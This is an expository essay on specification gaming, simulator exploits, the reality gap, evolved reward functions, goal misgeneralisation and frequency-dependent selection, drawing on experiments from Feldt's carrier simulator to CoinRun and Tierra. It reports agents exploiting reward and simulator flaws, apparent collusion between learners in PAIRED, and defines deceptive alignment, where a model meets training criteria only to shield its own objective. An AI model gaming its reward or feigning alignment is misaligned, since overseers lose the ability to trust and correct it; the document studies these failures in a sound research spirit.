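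In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier, by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected the search to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he checked the evolutionary algorithm, found no bug, and then examined the simulator. Some controllers produced a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded some of the most violent landings as putting no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

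Fixing one flaw in a simulator does not show that it has no others. William Punch and a group of physicists used a well-tested model of the forces between atoms to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

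Some simulators are now neural networks that have learned to imitate a world from recordings of it. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber evolved a small controller inside a learned version of the video game *Doom*, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. In early runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These effects do not occur in the real game. The controller's odd movements led to situations unlike those in the recordings, where the network's predictions were wrong. The controller also received the network's internal states, which made the network easier to manipulate. Such a flaw is harder to repair than Feldt's because no line of code in the network contains the mistake.

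### Food, then poison

An environment can reveal the answer to a task even when it contains no programming errors. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetimes which objects are safe to eat. They randomly reassigned the edible and poisonous objects in every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answer. Each network encountered the objects several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating them.

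Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only needed to refuse an object if the last one was food and eat it if the last one was poison. Within the experiment, this rule worked as well as real learning, and no number of further trials in the same order could have distinguished the two. The team solved the problem by randomising the order, whereas simulating the apples and mushrooms more accurately would have made no difference.

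### The evolved radio

Evolving behaviour in the physical world avoids simulation errors but exposes the search to everything in its surroundings. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Layzell evolved on a board of programmable switches connecting ten transistors. The task was to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kHz. Engineers normally time such a circuit with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult and expensive to build into chips, so Layzell left them out.

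A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates. In preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to start from, so Layzell also rewarded any output signal, even noise. For a measured frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The terms f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, f<sub>target</sub> is 25 kHz, and k is a constant that converts frequency into voltage. The ratio f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub> rewards a steady frequency. When f was 60 Hz or below, only a counted.

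Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals happened to be steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The printed circuit board's tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate reacted to a hand held nearby.

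Layzell set the threshold at 60 Hz so that circuits could not score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. He had foreseen that a circuit might use a signal from its surroundings, and he excluded the one he knew about.

Even genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings. One stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Replacing transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to zero volts, and they stopped working without it. Tests on the same bench with the oscilloscope attached would not have revealed this dependence.

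Bird and Layzell regard the radio as more of a discovery than a failure. They argue that a search in simulation cannot produce a truly new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect a device. They accept that circuits like the radio often fail under other conditions. Tighter constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would also rule out unconventional designs like this one.

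### Hide-and-seek

The best-known later example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program changes the connection weights of a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward serves as a fitness function, although nothing reproduces. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, as many seekers, movable boxes, two ramps, and walls in random positions. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders earned +1 at each moment when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

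Each team's progress gave the other a new problem to solve, and six strategies appeared in order:

| Strategy | Team | Appeared after about |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | the start |
| Building shelters from boxes | hiders | 25 million games |
| Climbing in with a ramp | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" on boxes | seekers | 380 million |
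| Locking all boxes before building | hiders | later still |

The team expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and ride it to the shelter. Before the team restricted the playing area, hiders could also pick up something to hide behind and run away for ever. Hiders also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and leave the game.

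Baker and colleagues list box surfing both as one of their six strategies and as one of the inaccuracies that the agents exploited. Both descriptions are fair. The seekers learned to use ramps and to surf on boxes in response to the same reward, and only a person who knows how boxes ought to behave can say that using ramps is tool use and box surfing is a bug. The reward does little to help distinguish them, since the two teams' rewards always sum to zero and a team can improve greatly without scoring more.

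Later work with several agents has also produced both kinds of result. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gave a team in a simulated battle only a single goal state to reach. By 2 million steps, the agents had tried several distinct strategies but had not yet reached the goal. In contrast, Dharna and colleagues describe agents in training for battles in the game *StarCraft II* whose rewards rose as planned. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw them running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in program took over and fought rather well for them.

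The same collection describes apparent collusion between learners. In a method called PAIRED, one program sets tasks for two others and is rewarded with the difference between their scores, which should lead it to set tasks that are hard but possible. When researchers tried this with a simulated robot, the task-setter seemed to distinguish between the learners and applied stronger forces to the one that was supposed to do badly. The researchers never established how it told them apart.

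*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited hide-and-seek with an agent built on a pretrained model, which already has general knowledge about ramps and walls. One hider and one seeker saw the world only through generated images, acted by writing short programs, and wrote down lessons for the next round after every five games. In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter by round 4 and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. *AgentGarten* cautions against comparing these results directly with the 2019 agents' 25 million and 100 million games, because those agents started from random weights. Its seekers used ramps much as a person would, and one moved its ramp closer to the wall after a jump fell short.

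Human knowledge may well steer a search towards the intended uses of objects first, but the search can still find flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from *NetHack*, a dungeon game in which the task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Martin Klissarov and his collaborators used a language model's assessments of progress to reward exploration, and their agent succeeded in 40% of games, far more than they expected. It had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. During a hallucination, every monster keeps changing its appearance, and when one looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier methods had not found this exploit in the same environment. The absence of exploits in past runs is therefore weak evidence that an environment has no flaws, particularly once a stronger search method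 is used.

### Crossing the reality gap

An exploit inside a game does little harm, but a robot controller that relies on a flaw in its simulator will fail on the real robot. This is one cause of the reality gap, the loss of performance when behaviour adapted in simulation moves to the physical world. Evolving controllers on real robots instead is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment that evolved simple obstacle avoidance on a real robot and took 65 hours for 100 generations.

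The usual answer at the time was to make the simulator as accurate as possible. Jakobi argued that a simulator can be crude as long as controllers cannot profit from the parts that are wrong. His method has three steps:

1. Choose the few interactions between robot and world that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and model those.
2. Identify everything else in the simulation that a controller could come to depend on, and change it at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on any of it will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore it.
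3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly between trials too, so that controllers have to tolerate the difference between the model and the real robot.

Conditions have to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues had added extra noise to every trial, which made the noise another regularity that controllers could use, like the alternating food and poison. The controllers that evolved did use it, and they scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the real robot.

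His first demonstration used a Khepera, a robot less than 6 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards the side where the lamp had been. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. The simulated robot travelled down one straight corridor, then was moved instantly to the middle of another and turned through ninety degrees. The main difference from a real maze was the wall behind the robot after this jump, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that wall vary unpredictably between trials. He also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 cm and the length of the first from 40 to 60 cm. In a second set of experiments, a larger robot had to tell a triangle from a square with a camera and steer towards the triangle. Jakobi reports that controllers that were reliable in simulation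 behaved extremely robustly on both robots. He judged success by whether the robot did the task, even if its movements differed from those in simulation.

With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves, so the designer can tell that the method has failed. The second step is more dangerous because the designer has to notice every feature that a controller might exploit, and Jakobi admits that some are hard to spot. Layzell's experience with mains hum shows how easily a careful engineer can miss one.

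Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed a remedy in 2013 that does not require such a list. They suspected that controllers often score highest in simulation by exploiting badly modelled physics, so that high scores conflict with successful transfer to the real robot. Their transferability approach tests a few controllers on the real robot during the search and measures how much their behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these measurements to build a statistical model that predicts the discrepancy for untested controllers. The search then optimises for both a high simulated score and a small predicted discrepancy, while further trials on the robot improve the model. About ten physical trials were enough to find good controllers for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker. The method does not correct the simulator's errors, so it can help only if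 some good behaviour exists where the simulator is accurate.

Randomised simulation, usually called domain randomisation, applies Jakobi's idea on a much larger scale. Engineers vary friction, masses, sizes, delays and lighting across many simulated trials, hoping that the real world will fall within the range. OpenAI used it in 2018 to train Dactyl, a robot hand that turns a block to requested positions. The trained controller averaged about 43 successful turns in a row in simulation and about 19 on the physical hand, where half the trials ended at 13 or fewer. A controller trained without randomisation managed about one on the physical hand. Randomisation therefore made the controller usable on the physical hand, but it still lost more than half of its simulated performance.

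More recent methods also correct the simulator. ASAP, published in 2025 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, first trains a humanoid robot in simulation to imitate human movements. It then records how the real robot moves, learns a correction that makes the simulated robot respond in the same way, and continues training in the corrected simulator. ASAP therefore seeks the accuracy that Jakobi deliberately did without, and its correction depends on the range of movements recorded. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the gap's causes and remedies, still describes it as an open research problem, but predicts that simulation will offer a cost-effective way to develop the next generation of robots.

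### Xenobots

Designs evolved in simulation are even harder to transfer to living material, because the parts have behaviour of their own. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described xenobots, bodies less than a millimetre wide that they had evolved in simulation and built from *Xenopus laevis* frog cells. The simulator assembled bodies from passive blocks and rhythmically contracting blocks, and selected those that travelled furthest. In the physical xenobots, skin cells served as the passive blocks and heart muscle cells as the contracting ones.

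The team could not control when each muscle cell would contract, so they tested the simulated designs with random variation in the contractions and kept those that still moved well, much as Jakobi would have advised. They also discarded shapes that would be too difficult to make. Blackiston then built some of the remaining designs by hand under a microscope, and the living bodies moved broadly as predicted.

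The built organisms also closed their wounds when the researchers cut them, although the simulated blocks had no capacity to heal. In 2021 the same four researchers reported that clusters of frog skin cells, which swim with tiny hairs called cilia, pushed loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimming clusters. Nobody had selected for this form of replication. The team then selected for it and evolved a parent shape, roughly a ball with a mouth cut into it, that kept the process going for more generations. Both behaviours were harmless in a laboratory dish, but testing in the original simulator could not have revealed them.

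## Goals that evolve inside an agent

An agent that learns by trial and error during its life needs a standard for judging which results are better. The selection criterion cannot provide one. An animal cannot learn from its own death, and if it makes a million movements in its life and leaves three offspring, the number of offspring is far too little information to sort the useful movements from the useless ones.

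The survey *Learning and evolution* describes this as a mismatch in feedback. Selection works with a single value for each life, the number of offspring, while the senses supply information all the time. That information shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing, but evolution may be able to turn some of it into a reward signal that the animal generates itself. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) describe how evolution slowly changes the reward across generations, while learning quickly adjusts behaviour to maximise it.

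Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that at least part of the standard has to be innate. If an animal had learned its standard, another standard must have guided that learning, and the regress can end only in a standard the animal has from birth. They also distinguish pleasure from benefit. Pleasure is not a feature of the physical world, so a species has to evolve the tendency to feel it in circumstances that help reproduction.

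### Ackley and Littman's two networks

The classic model comes from Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent on it has two small neural networks, an evaluation network and an action network, and at every time step it goes through the same cycle:

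1. The evaluation network converts the agent's present state, including its energy, into a single number E for how good that state is.
2. The agent subtracts the number from the previous step. The difference, r = E<sub>now</sub> − E<sub>before</sub>, is its reward or punishment for what it has just done.
3. A learning rule changes the weights of the action network so that rewarded actions become more likely and punished ones less likely.
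4. The altered action network picks one of four directions in which to move.

The genome holds the weights of the evaluation network, which stay fixed for life, and the starting weights of the action network. Offspring inherit those starting weights but nothing the parent has learned. Selection is implicit, in that agents reproduce if they gather enough energy before they starve or meet a predator.

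Suppose an agent's evaluation network outputs 0.4 when the agent is some distance from a plant and 0.6 when it is beside one. Each approach then produces a reward of 0.2, and the agent learns to approach plants. If the two numbers were reversed, the same learning rule would train it just as efficiently to keep away from food. No experience could correct this error, because the agent judges every experience by the faulty network, so the error disappears only when the agent's line dies out.

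Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before extinction. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner. The original chapter reported few settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the model in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps.

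| Agents | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Runs still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 92 |

The three original conditions ranked in the same order, but the new figures give only modest support to the idea that evolved goals help. Adding evolution to learning gained about 61 steps, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Replacing the neural networks with a list of two weighted rules gained 202 steps, more than three times as much. The 2,000-step cut-off probably explains part of this, since it leaves selection little time to improve anything, and Ackley and Littman reported some of their effects only after more than three million steps.

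### Good behaviour with a bad goal

In those long runs, Ackley and Littman examined the genes that affect how agents respond to food. In early generations, the genes for evaluating food stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for starting actions varied. Later the pattern reversed. Mitchell and Forrest report that this was explained as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which ordinary selection gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed an evaluation network that rated food highly. Once they approached food from birth, a mutation that spoiled the evaluation did little harm.

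Ackley and Littman called a related effect "shielding". Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it as a well-adapted innate action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. Such an agent can behave excellently while learning by the wrong standard, and an observer who watches it for an ordinary lifetime will see only the behaviour. If someone then gives it a longer life or a faster learning rule, learning has more opportunity to shift its behaviour towards the wrong standard. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this model or measured its strength.

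Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman had also made evaluation fairly easy, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determined which agents survived and reproduced. Batali and Grundy therefore built worlds without such clues. One world has sixteen states, each a string of four binary digits, and each action flips one digit. States with two 1s raise fitness, states with three or four lower it, and the others have no effect on it. In some of these worlds, agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often made behaviour more adaptive.

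### Values in Avida

Ackley and Littman supplied the evaluation network, and evolution only had to find its weights. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) supplied no such network in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, where they started populations in Avida from an organism that could reproduce but not sense or move. Mutation could add instructions to read the current square, turn by 45 degrees, or step forwards or backwards.

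Each organism began life on a trail of nutrients. Squares on straight stretches always read 0, and empty squares off the trail read −1. Squares at left turns carried one number and squares at right turns another, both between 1 and 100. The system drew new numbers for every organism, so a genome could not encode which number meant left. The organism's score was the number of new nutrient squares it visited minus the number of empty squares it visited, all divided by the length of the trail. A higher score made its offspring run faster, but the organism could not sense its score.

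Learning was rare. Most organisms that finished the trail used a reflex that Pontes and colleagues call error recovery. At every turn they went in a preferred direction and, if that led to an empty square, stepped back and turned the other way. This typically scored 78–84% of the maximum. Organisms that also remembered which number had led to a wrong turn could score 97–99%. In one lineage, a single mutation caused the organism to store the number it had just read after each recovery, which raised its score from 81% to 98% in one generation. Its ancestors had carried the code for storing numbers for many generations without it improving their scores.

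Pontes and colleagues did not set out to study motivation, but they found that some of the earliest traits to evolve in every experiment served to evaluate experience. These traits began as arbitrary biases, such as constant movement or a preference for turning one way, and selection kept the useful ones, including avoiding empty squares. Once the organisms evolved the ability to learn, an empty square acted as a punishment, and they came to avoid the response that had led them there. The evaluations were implicit in the program as a whole, and no separate module marked things as good or bad.

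The best evidence that these programs have values, and not just a reflex to step back when they read −1, comes from ten lineages that could relearn repeatedly. When the researchers swapped the numbers that signalled left and right, or replaced them with new ones, these organisms went wrong, recovered, changed their response and continued without further error. Their response to the numbers changed but they still avoided empty squares, so it is reasonable to call that avoidance the standard that their learning serves.

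This standard still differs from the score. The organisms avoid squares that read −1, which always happened to be empty in their world. If an experimenter relabelled the nutrients as −1, the organisms would presumably learn to avoid them.

### Why the best reward is often not fitness

The gap between an agent's standard and the selection criterion might look like a flaw that more evolution would remove. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed why it may remain. They define the optimal reward function for a given learning agent as

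r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h).

- R is the set of reward functions that the agent could have.
- h is the whole history that results when the agent learns with reward r in an environment drawn from a given distribution.
- F is the fitness function, which scores that history.

The fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, while the reward function r scores its state from moment to moment. The best r depends on both the environments and the agent, since an agent that learns or plans differently may do best with a different reward.

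In their first experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and a meal removes hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn with them for 75,000 steps. The best one was:

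| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward loses an extra 0.04 per step while it is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind, but the penalty had to be the right size. Other rewards kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents achieved less fitness because their rewards put too much weight on avoiding thirst.

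In principle, the agent's learning rule would eventually find the best behaviour if only eating were rewarded, but the agent does not live long enough to learn the connection between drinking and later meals. A penalty for thirst helps because it gives the agent feedback when it drinks, well before its next meal.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the same idea to designers. They simulated a bird that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors, for a designer who cares only about the number of worms eaten. The bird could also receive a novelty reward for actions it had not recently taken in the same place. When the bird could plan only a few steps ahead, this reward helped it search systematically and eat more. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no reward worked better than one for worms alone.

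The result was more striking when the bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. A bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about 0.0000086 per step, roughly 1/700 as many as a bird that moved at random. The best mixture of rewards weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, and a bird with that mixture ate 0.0745 worms per step. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked, and planned accordingly, ate 0.1153.

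Sorg and colleagues conclude that limited agents should often have goals that differ from their designer's. Their experiments cannot show how often this holds, because the worlds were tiny and the researchers chose extra rewards that seemed likely to help. The experiments do show that a useful goal can be tailored to an agent's weakness. If someone later gave the short-sighted bird perfect eyesight and unlimited planning but kept its old reward, it would probably still spend much of its time exploring the corridors for novelty and collect fewer worms than a bird rewarded only for worms.

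A badly chosen substitute reward can also work against selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) rewarded simulated agents for gaining energy, and the agents lost interest in mating as they learned. Learning therefore counteracted evolution until the researchers also rewarded mating.

### When red stops meaning food

A simple calculation shows how an inherited standard can fail. Suppose that 95% of red items in some world are food, worth +1, and the rest are poison, worth −1. An agent that values red and eats every red item gains on average

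0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 per item.

An agent that examines each item and eats only the food gains 0.95, minus whatever it loses by examining. Examination is therefore worthwhile only if that loss is less than 0.05 per item. If the loss is greater, selection favours agents that value red, even though a more accurate standard is available.

Suppose the world changes so that only 20% of red items are food. The agent that values red now gains 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 per item. In general it gains 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of red items that are food, so it loses when p is below half. The agent that examines items would gain 0.20 per item, minus the effort of examining. Before subtracting that effort, its advantage over the agent that values red has risen from 0.05 to 0.80 per item.

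Greater skill makes the loss larger. An agent that finds ten red items a day goes from gaining 9 in the first world to losing 6 in the second, and one that has learned to find thirty goes from gaining 27 to losing 18. Learning won't correct this if the agent counts each red item as a success. An agent with a more basic standard, such as how well nourished it is some time after a meal, could learn to like red in the first world and unlearn it in the second. But it would have to make mistakes before it learned, so in the first world selection might well favour an agent that liked red from birth.

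### Mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training or selection process, which they call the base optimiser, may produce a program that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an internal objective. They call such a program a mesa-optimiser and the situation mesa-optimisation. A mesa-optimiser is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training criterion in training but differs elsewhere, as the taste for red does. They also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a program understands that it is in training and meets the criterion only to protect its own objective from change. The small creatures in these experiments have no model of the process that selects them, so they are not evidence for or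 against deceptive alignment.

Ackley and Littman's agents fit the definition only loosely. They have an explicit internal standard and learn by searching for behaviour that satisfies it, but they never compare plans before acting. The term "goal misgeneralisation" applies whether or not an agent fits the definition. It describes an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards the wrong end.

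In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but in every training level, agents earned the same reward whether they headed for the end or for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

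A similar failure can occur without any goal, as *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) illustrates. Shkolnikov placed a simulated body in a dish with a food source and let small controllers take turns steering it. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near the food. When that time ran out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the body. The controllers received no reward and could not sense how much life they had left.

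In the first of three worlds, the population evolved a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding region without using the sensors. A hand-built controller that used them performed better. In the third world, the population evolved to steer by its food sensors. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the sensors. After the swap, a frozen controller steered away from the food, while a population still under selection evolved a new way to steer.

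Each controller in the sensing worlds is a fixed formula with twenty numbers that learns nothing during its lifetime, so it has no goal of its own in the sense used here, although Shkolnikov describes what evolved as "drive". The frozen controller's skill failed because the link between its sensors and its movements no longer worked. To a spectator it would look much like the CoinRun agent, since both moved steadily in the wrong direction.

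To tell the two apart, a test must change how the agent reaches the supposed goal while keeping that goal the same, as Pontes and colleagues did when they swapped the turn numbers. The answer may change over time, though. Bailey (2025) notes in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* that the rewards behind behaviour are hard to identify in open-ended settings, partly because goals arise within the system and change with the environment.

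### The comparison with human evolution

Both Hubinger et al. and Ecoffet et al. cite humans as a case in which selection for reproduction produced agents that pursue other goals. How much this case proves is disputed.

One objection is that evolution has no intentions, so people who use contraception defeat nobody's plan. This is correct, and Ecoffet and colleagues only assume for the sake of comparison that evolution's objective was to produce beneficial general intelligence. But the objection undermines only part of the analogy. Without a designer, there can be no gap between an intended purpose and the selection criterion, but there is still a gap between the criterion and what people actually pursue, which is what the example is meant to illustrate.

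Another objection is that the two processes change different things. CuriousApe11, in *natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that natural selection works broadly on a brain's architecture, initial state and way of learning. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts the connection weights themselves. A genome can influence adult desires only through many years of learning that it does not control, so a large gap in the human case need not imply an equally large one in a trained network. I think this is a good reason not to estimate a failure rate from human history. It does not show that direct training is safe, because the CoinRun agents were trained this way and still ran past the coin.

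That experiment also points to an advantage that engineers have over natural selection. Natural selection cannot prepare a species for conditions that none of its ancestors met, whereas Langosco and colleagues could anticipate a misplaced coin and add it to the training levels. Engineers have this advantage only for conditions they foresee.

It is also debatable how badly human goals have failed when judged by reproduction. The human population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, with much the same inherited desires. Other species also do well in places very unlike those in which they evolved. Zebra mussels, for example, have spread through North American waterways and displaced native species. Inherited tendencies do not always work against reproduction in a new environment, and one species with contraception is too small a sample to show how often they do.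 The human case shows that evolved goals can differ greatly from the criterion they were selected by. The experiments are better evidence of how such differences arise, because researchers know the criterion exactly and can change the environment on purpose.

### Whether a departure can be good

Ecoffet and colleagues think it may be desirable for the products of open-ended search to go beyond the criterion that selected them, particularly when that criterion was only an indirect means to something the researcher valued more. Most work on AI safety, by contrast, treats any gap between an agent's goals and the criterion as a danger. Their example is human reason, which first evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but which people can now use to ask where their desires come from and whether they are worth having. Ecoffet and colleagues credit much of what is valuable in human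 life to this freedom, and argue that a society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate those things as inefficient.

The argument refutes the view that every departure is a failure. A researcher who rewards survival hoping to get intelligence would be disappointed by agents that cared only about survival. But the argument does not help researchers decide which departures to welcome. The ability to pursue pleasure apart from its reproductive effects underlies drug addiction as well as art. Among the 3,240 rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent, some that differed from fitness beat the best fitness-based reward and others did much worse. Singh and colleagues could tell them apart by scoring them with a fitness function, but nobody has such a function for an ideal that the researcher never managed to write down.

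People approve of humanity's departure from reproductive fitness by appealing to values such as justice and love, but those values are themselves products of the departure. An agent that came to prize red objects above everything else would also approve of its departure by its own standard. Unlike people judging their own values, an engineer has to judge the goals of another agent, and that agent's approval of its goals is no evidence that they are good for anyone.

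Ecoffet and colleagues might reply that reflection makes the difference, since people can examine their desires and reject some. But they also report relatively strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of ability with almost any goal. Their example is a superintelligent machine that understands that its goal of making paperclips is trivial and pursues it anyway. If that is possible, the ability to reflect does not guarantee a good outcome, and a researcher who hopes for a beneficial departure needs evidence about the particular goals that have evolved.

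## Conflicting strategies in one population

An agent with exactly the goal its designer wanted can still lose to an agent with a different goal, because each member's success in a population depends partly on what the others do. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a strategy's fitness changes with how common it and its rivals are. In the negative form, a trait is an advantage only while it is rare, so a rare strategy spreads until it is too common to have an advantage, and its rivals survive alongside it. Lehman and colleagues count negative frequency dependence among the forces that make evolution diversify.

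### Hawks and doves

The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work that John Maynard Smith and George Price (of the Price equation) published in 1973. Members of a population meet in random pairs and compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs 4. A dove threatens but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of the prize or the injury. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of the prize and nobody gets hurt. The average payoffs are:

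| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (2 − 4)/2 = −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If p is the proportion of hawks, a hawk earns on average −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p, and a dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/2, where everyone earns 0.5. When fewer than half the population are hawks, hawks earn more than doves and become more common, but when more than half are, they fight each other too often and become rarer. The population therefore settles into half hawks and half doves, or into individuals who each play hawk half the time. If all were doves, each would earn 1, twice what they earn in the mixed population, but the first hawk to appear among them would earn 2.

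The Price equation splits this loss into a selection term and a transmission term. Suppose that 10% of the population are hawks and that each member leaves exact copies in proportion to its payoff. Hawks earn 1.7 and doves 0.9, so the mean is 0.98. If the trait is payoff, the selection term is +0.059, because high earners leave more copies. But hawks make up 17% of the next generation, so members of both types earn less than their parents did, and the transmission term is −0.099. The mean payoff falls to 0.94.

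In this game, a designer could score each member by the same quantity the designer wants to increase across the population. Selection would still lower the average of that quantity, even with no loophole in the score and no bug in the environment.

### Tierra

Conflicts also arose in Tierra, although nobody had written a game of this kind into it. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Programs, which Ray calls creatures, occupy the soup and take turns to run, each on its own simulated processor. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins to remove creatures. It generally removes the oldest first, but errors move a creature up the queue.

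Ray wrote only the first creature, which is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It divides. The offspring gets a processor of its own, and the parent starts on another copy.

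A creature cannot write to another creature's memory, but it can read and run the code there. It finds routines by pattern rather than by address, so a call goes to the nearest matching pattern, even one inside a neighbour.

A change to a single bit of the ancestor can therefore produce a parasite, by turning the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the creature's end. The mutant measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, which do not include the copying routine. Its offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when one is near an ancestor, its search finds the ancestor's copying routine, and its processor runs that routine to copy itself. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They do not damage their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space and have much less to copy.

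Parasites have an advantage only while hosts are plentiful. A parasite usually searches no further than 200 to 400 instructions away, so when hosts are scarce, most parasites find no copying routine, make errors, and are killed by the reaper. The hosts then recover. When Ray switched mutation off and kept hosts and parasites together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey do.

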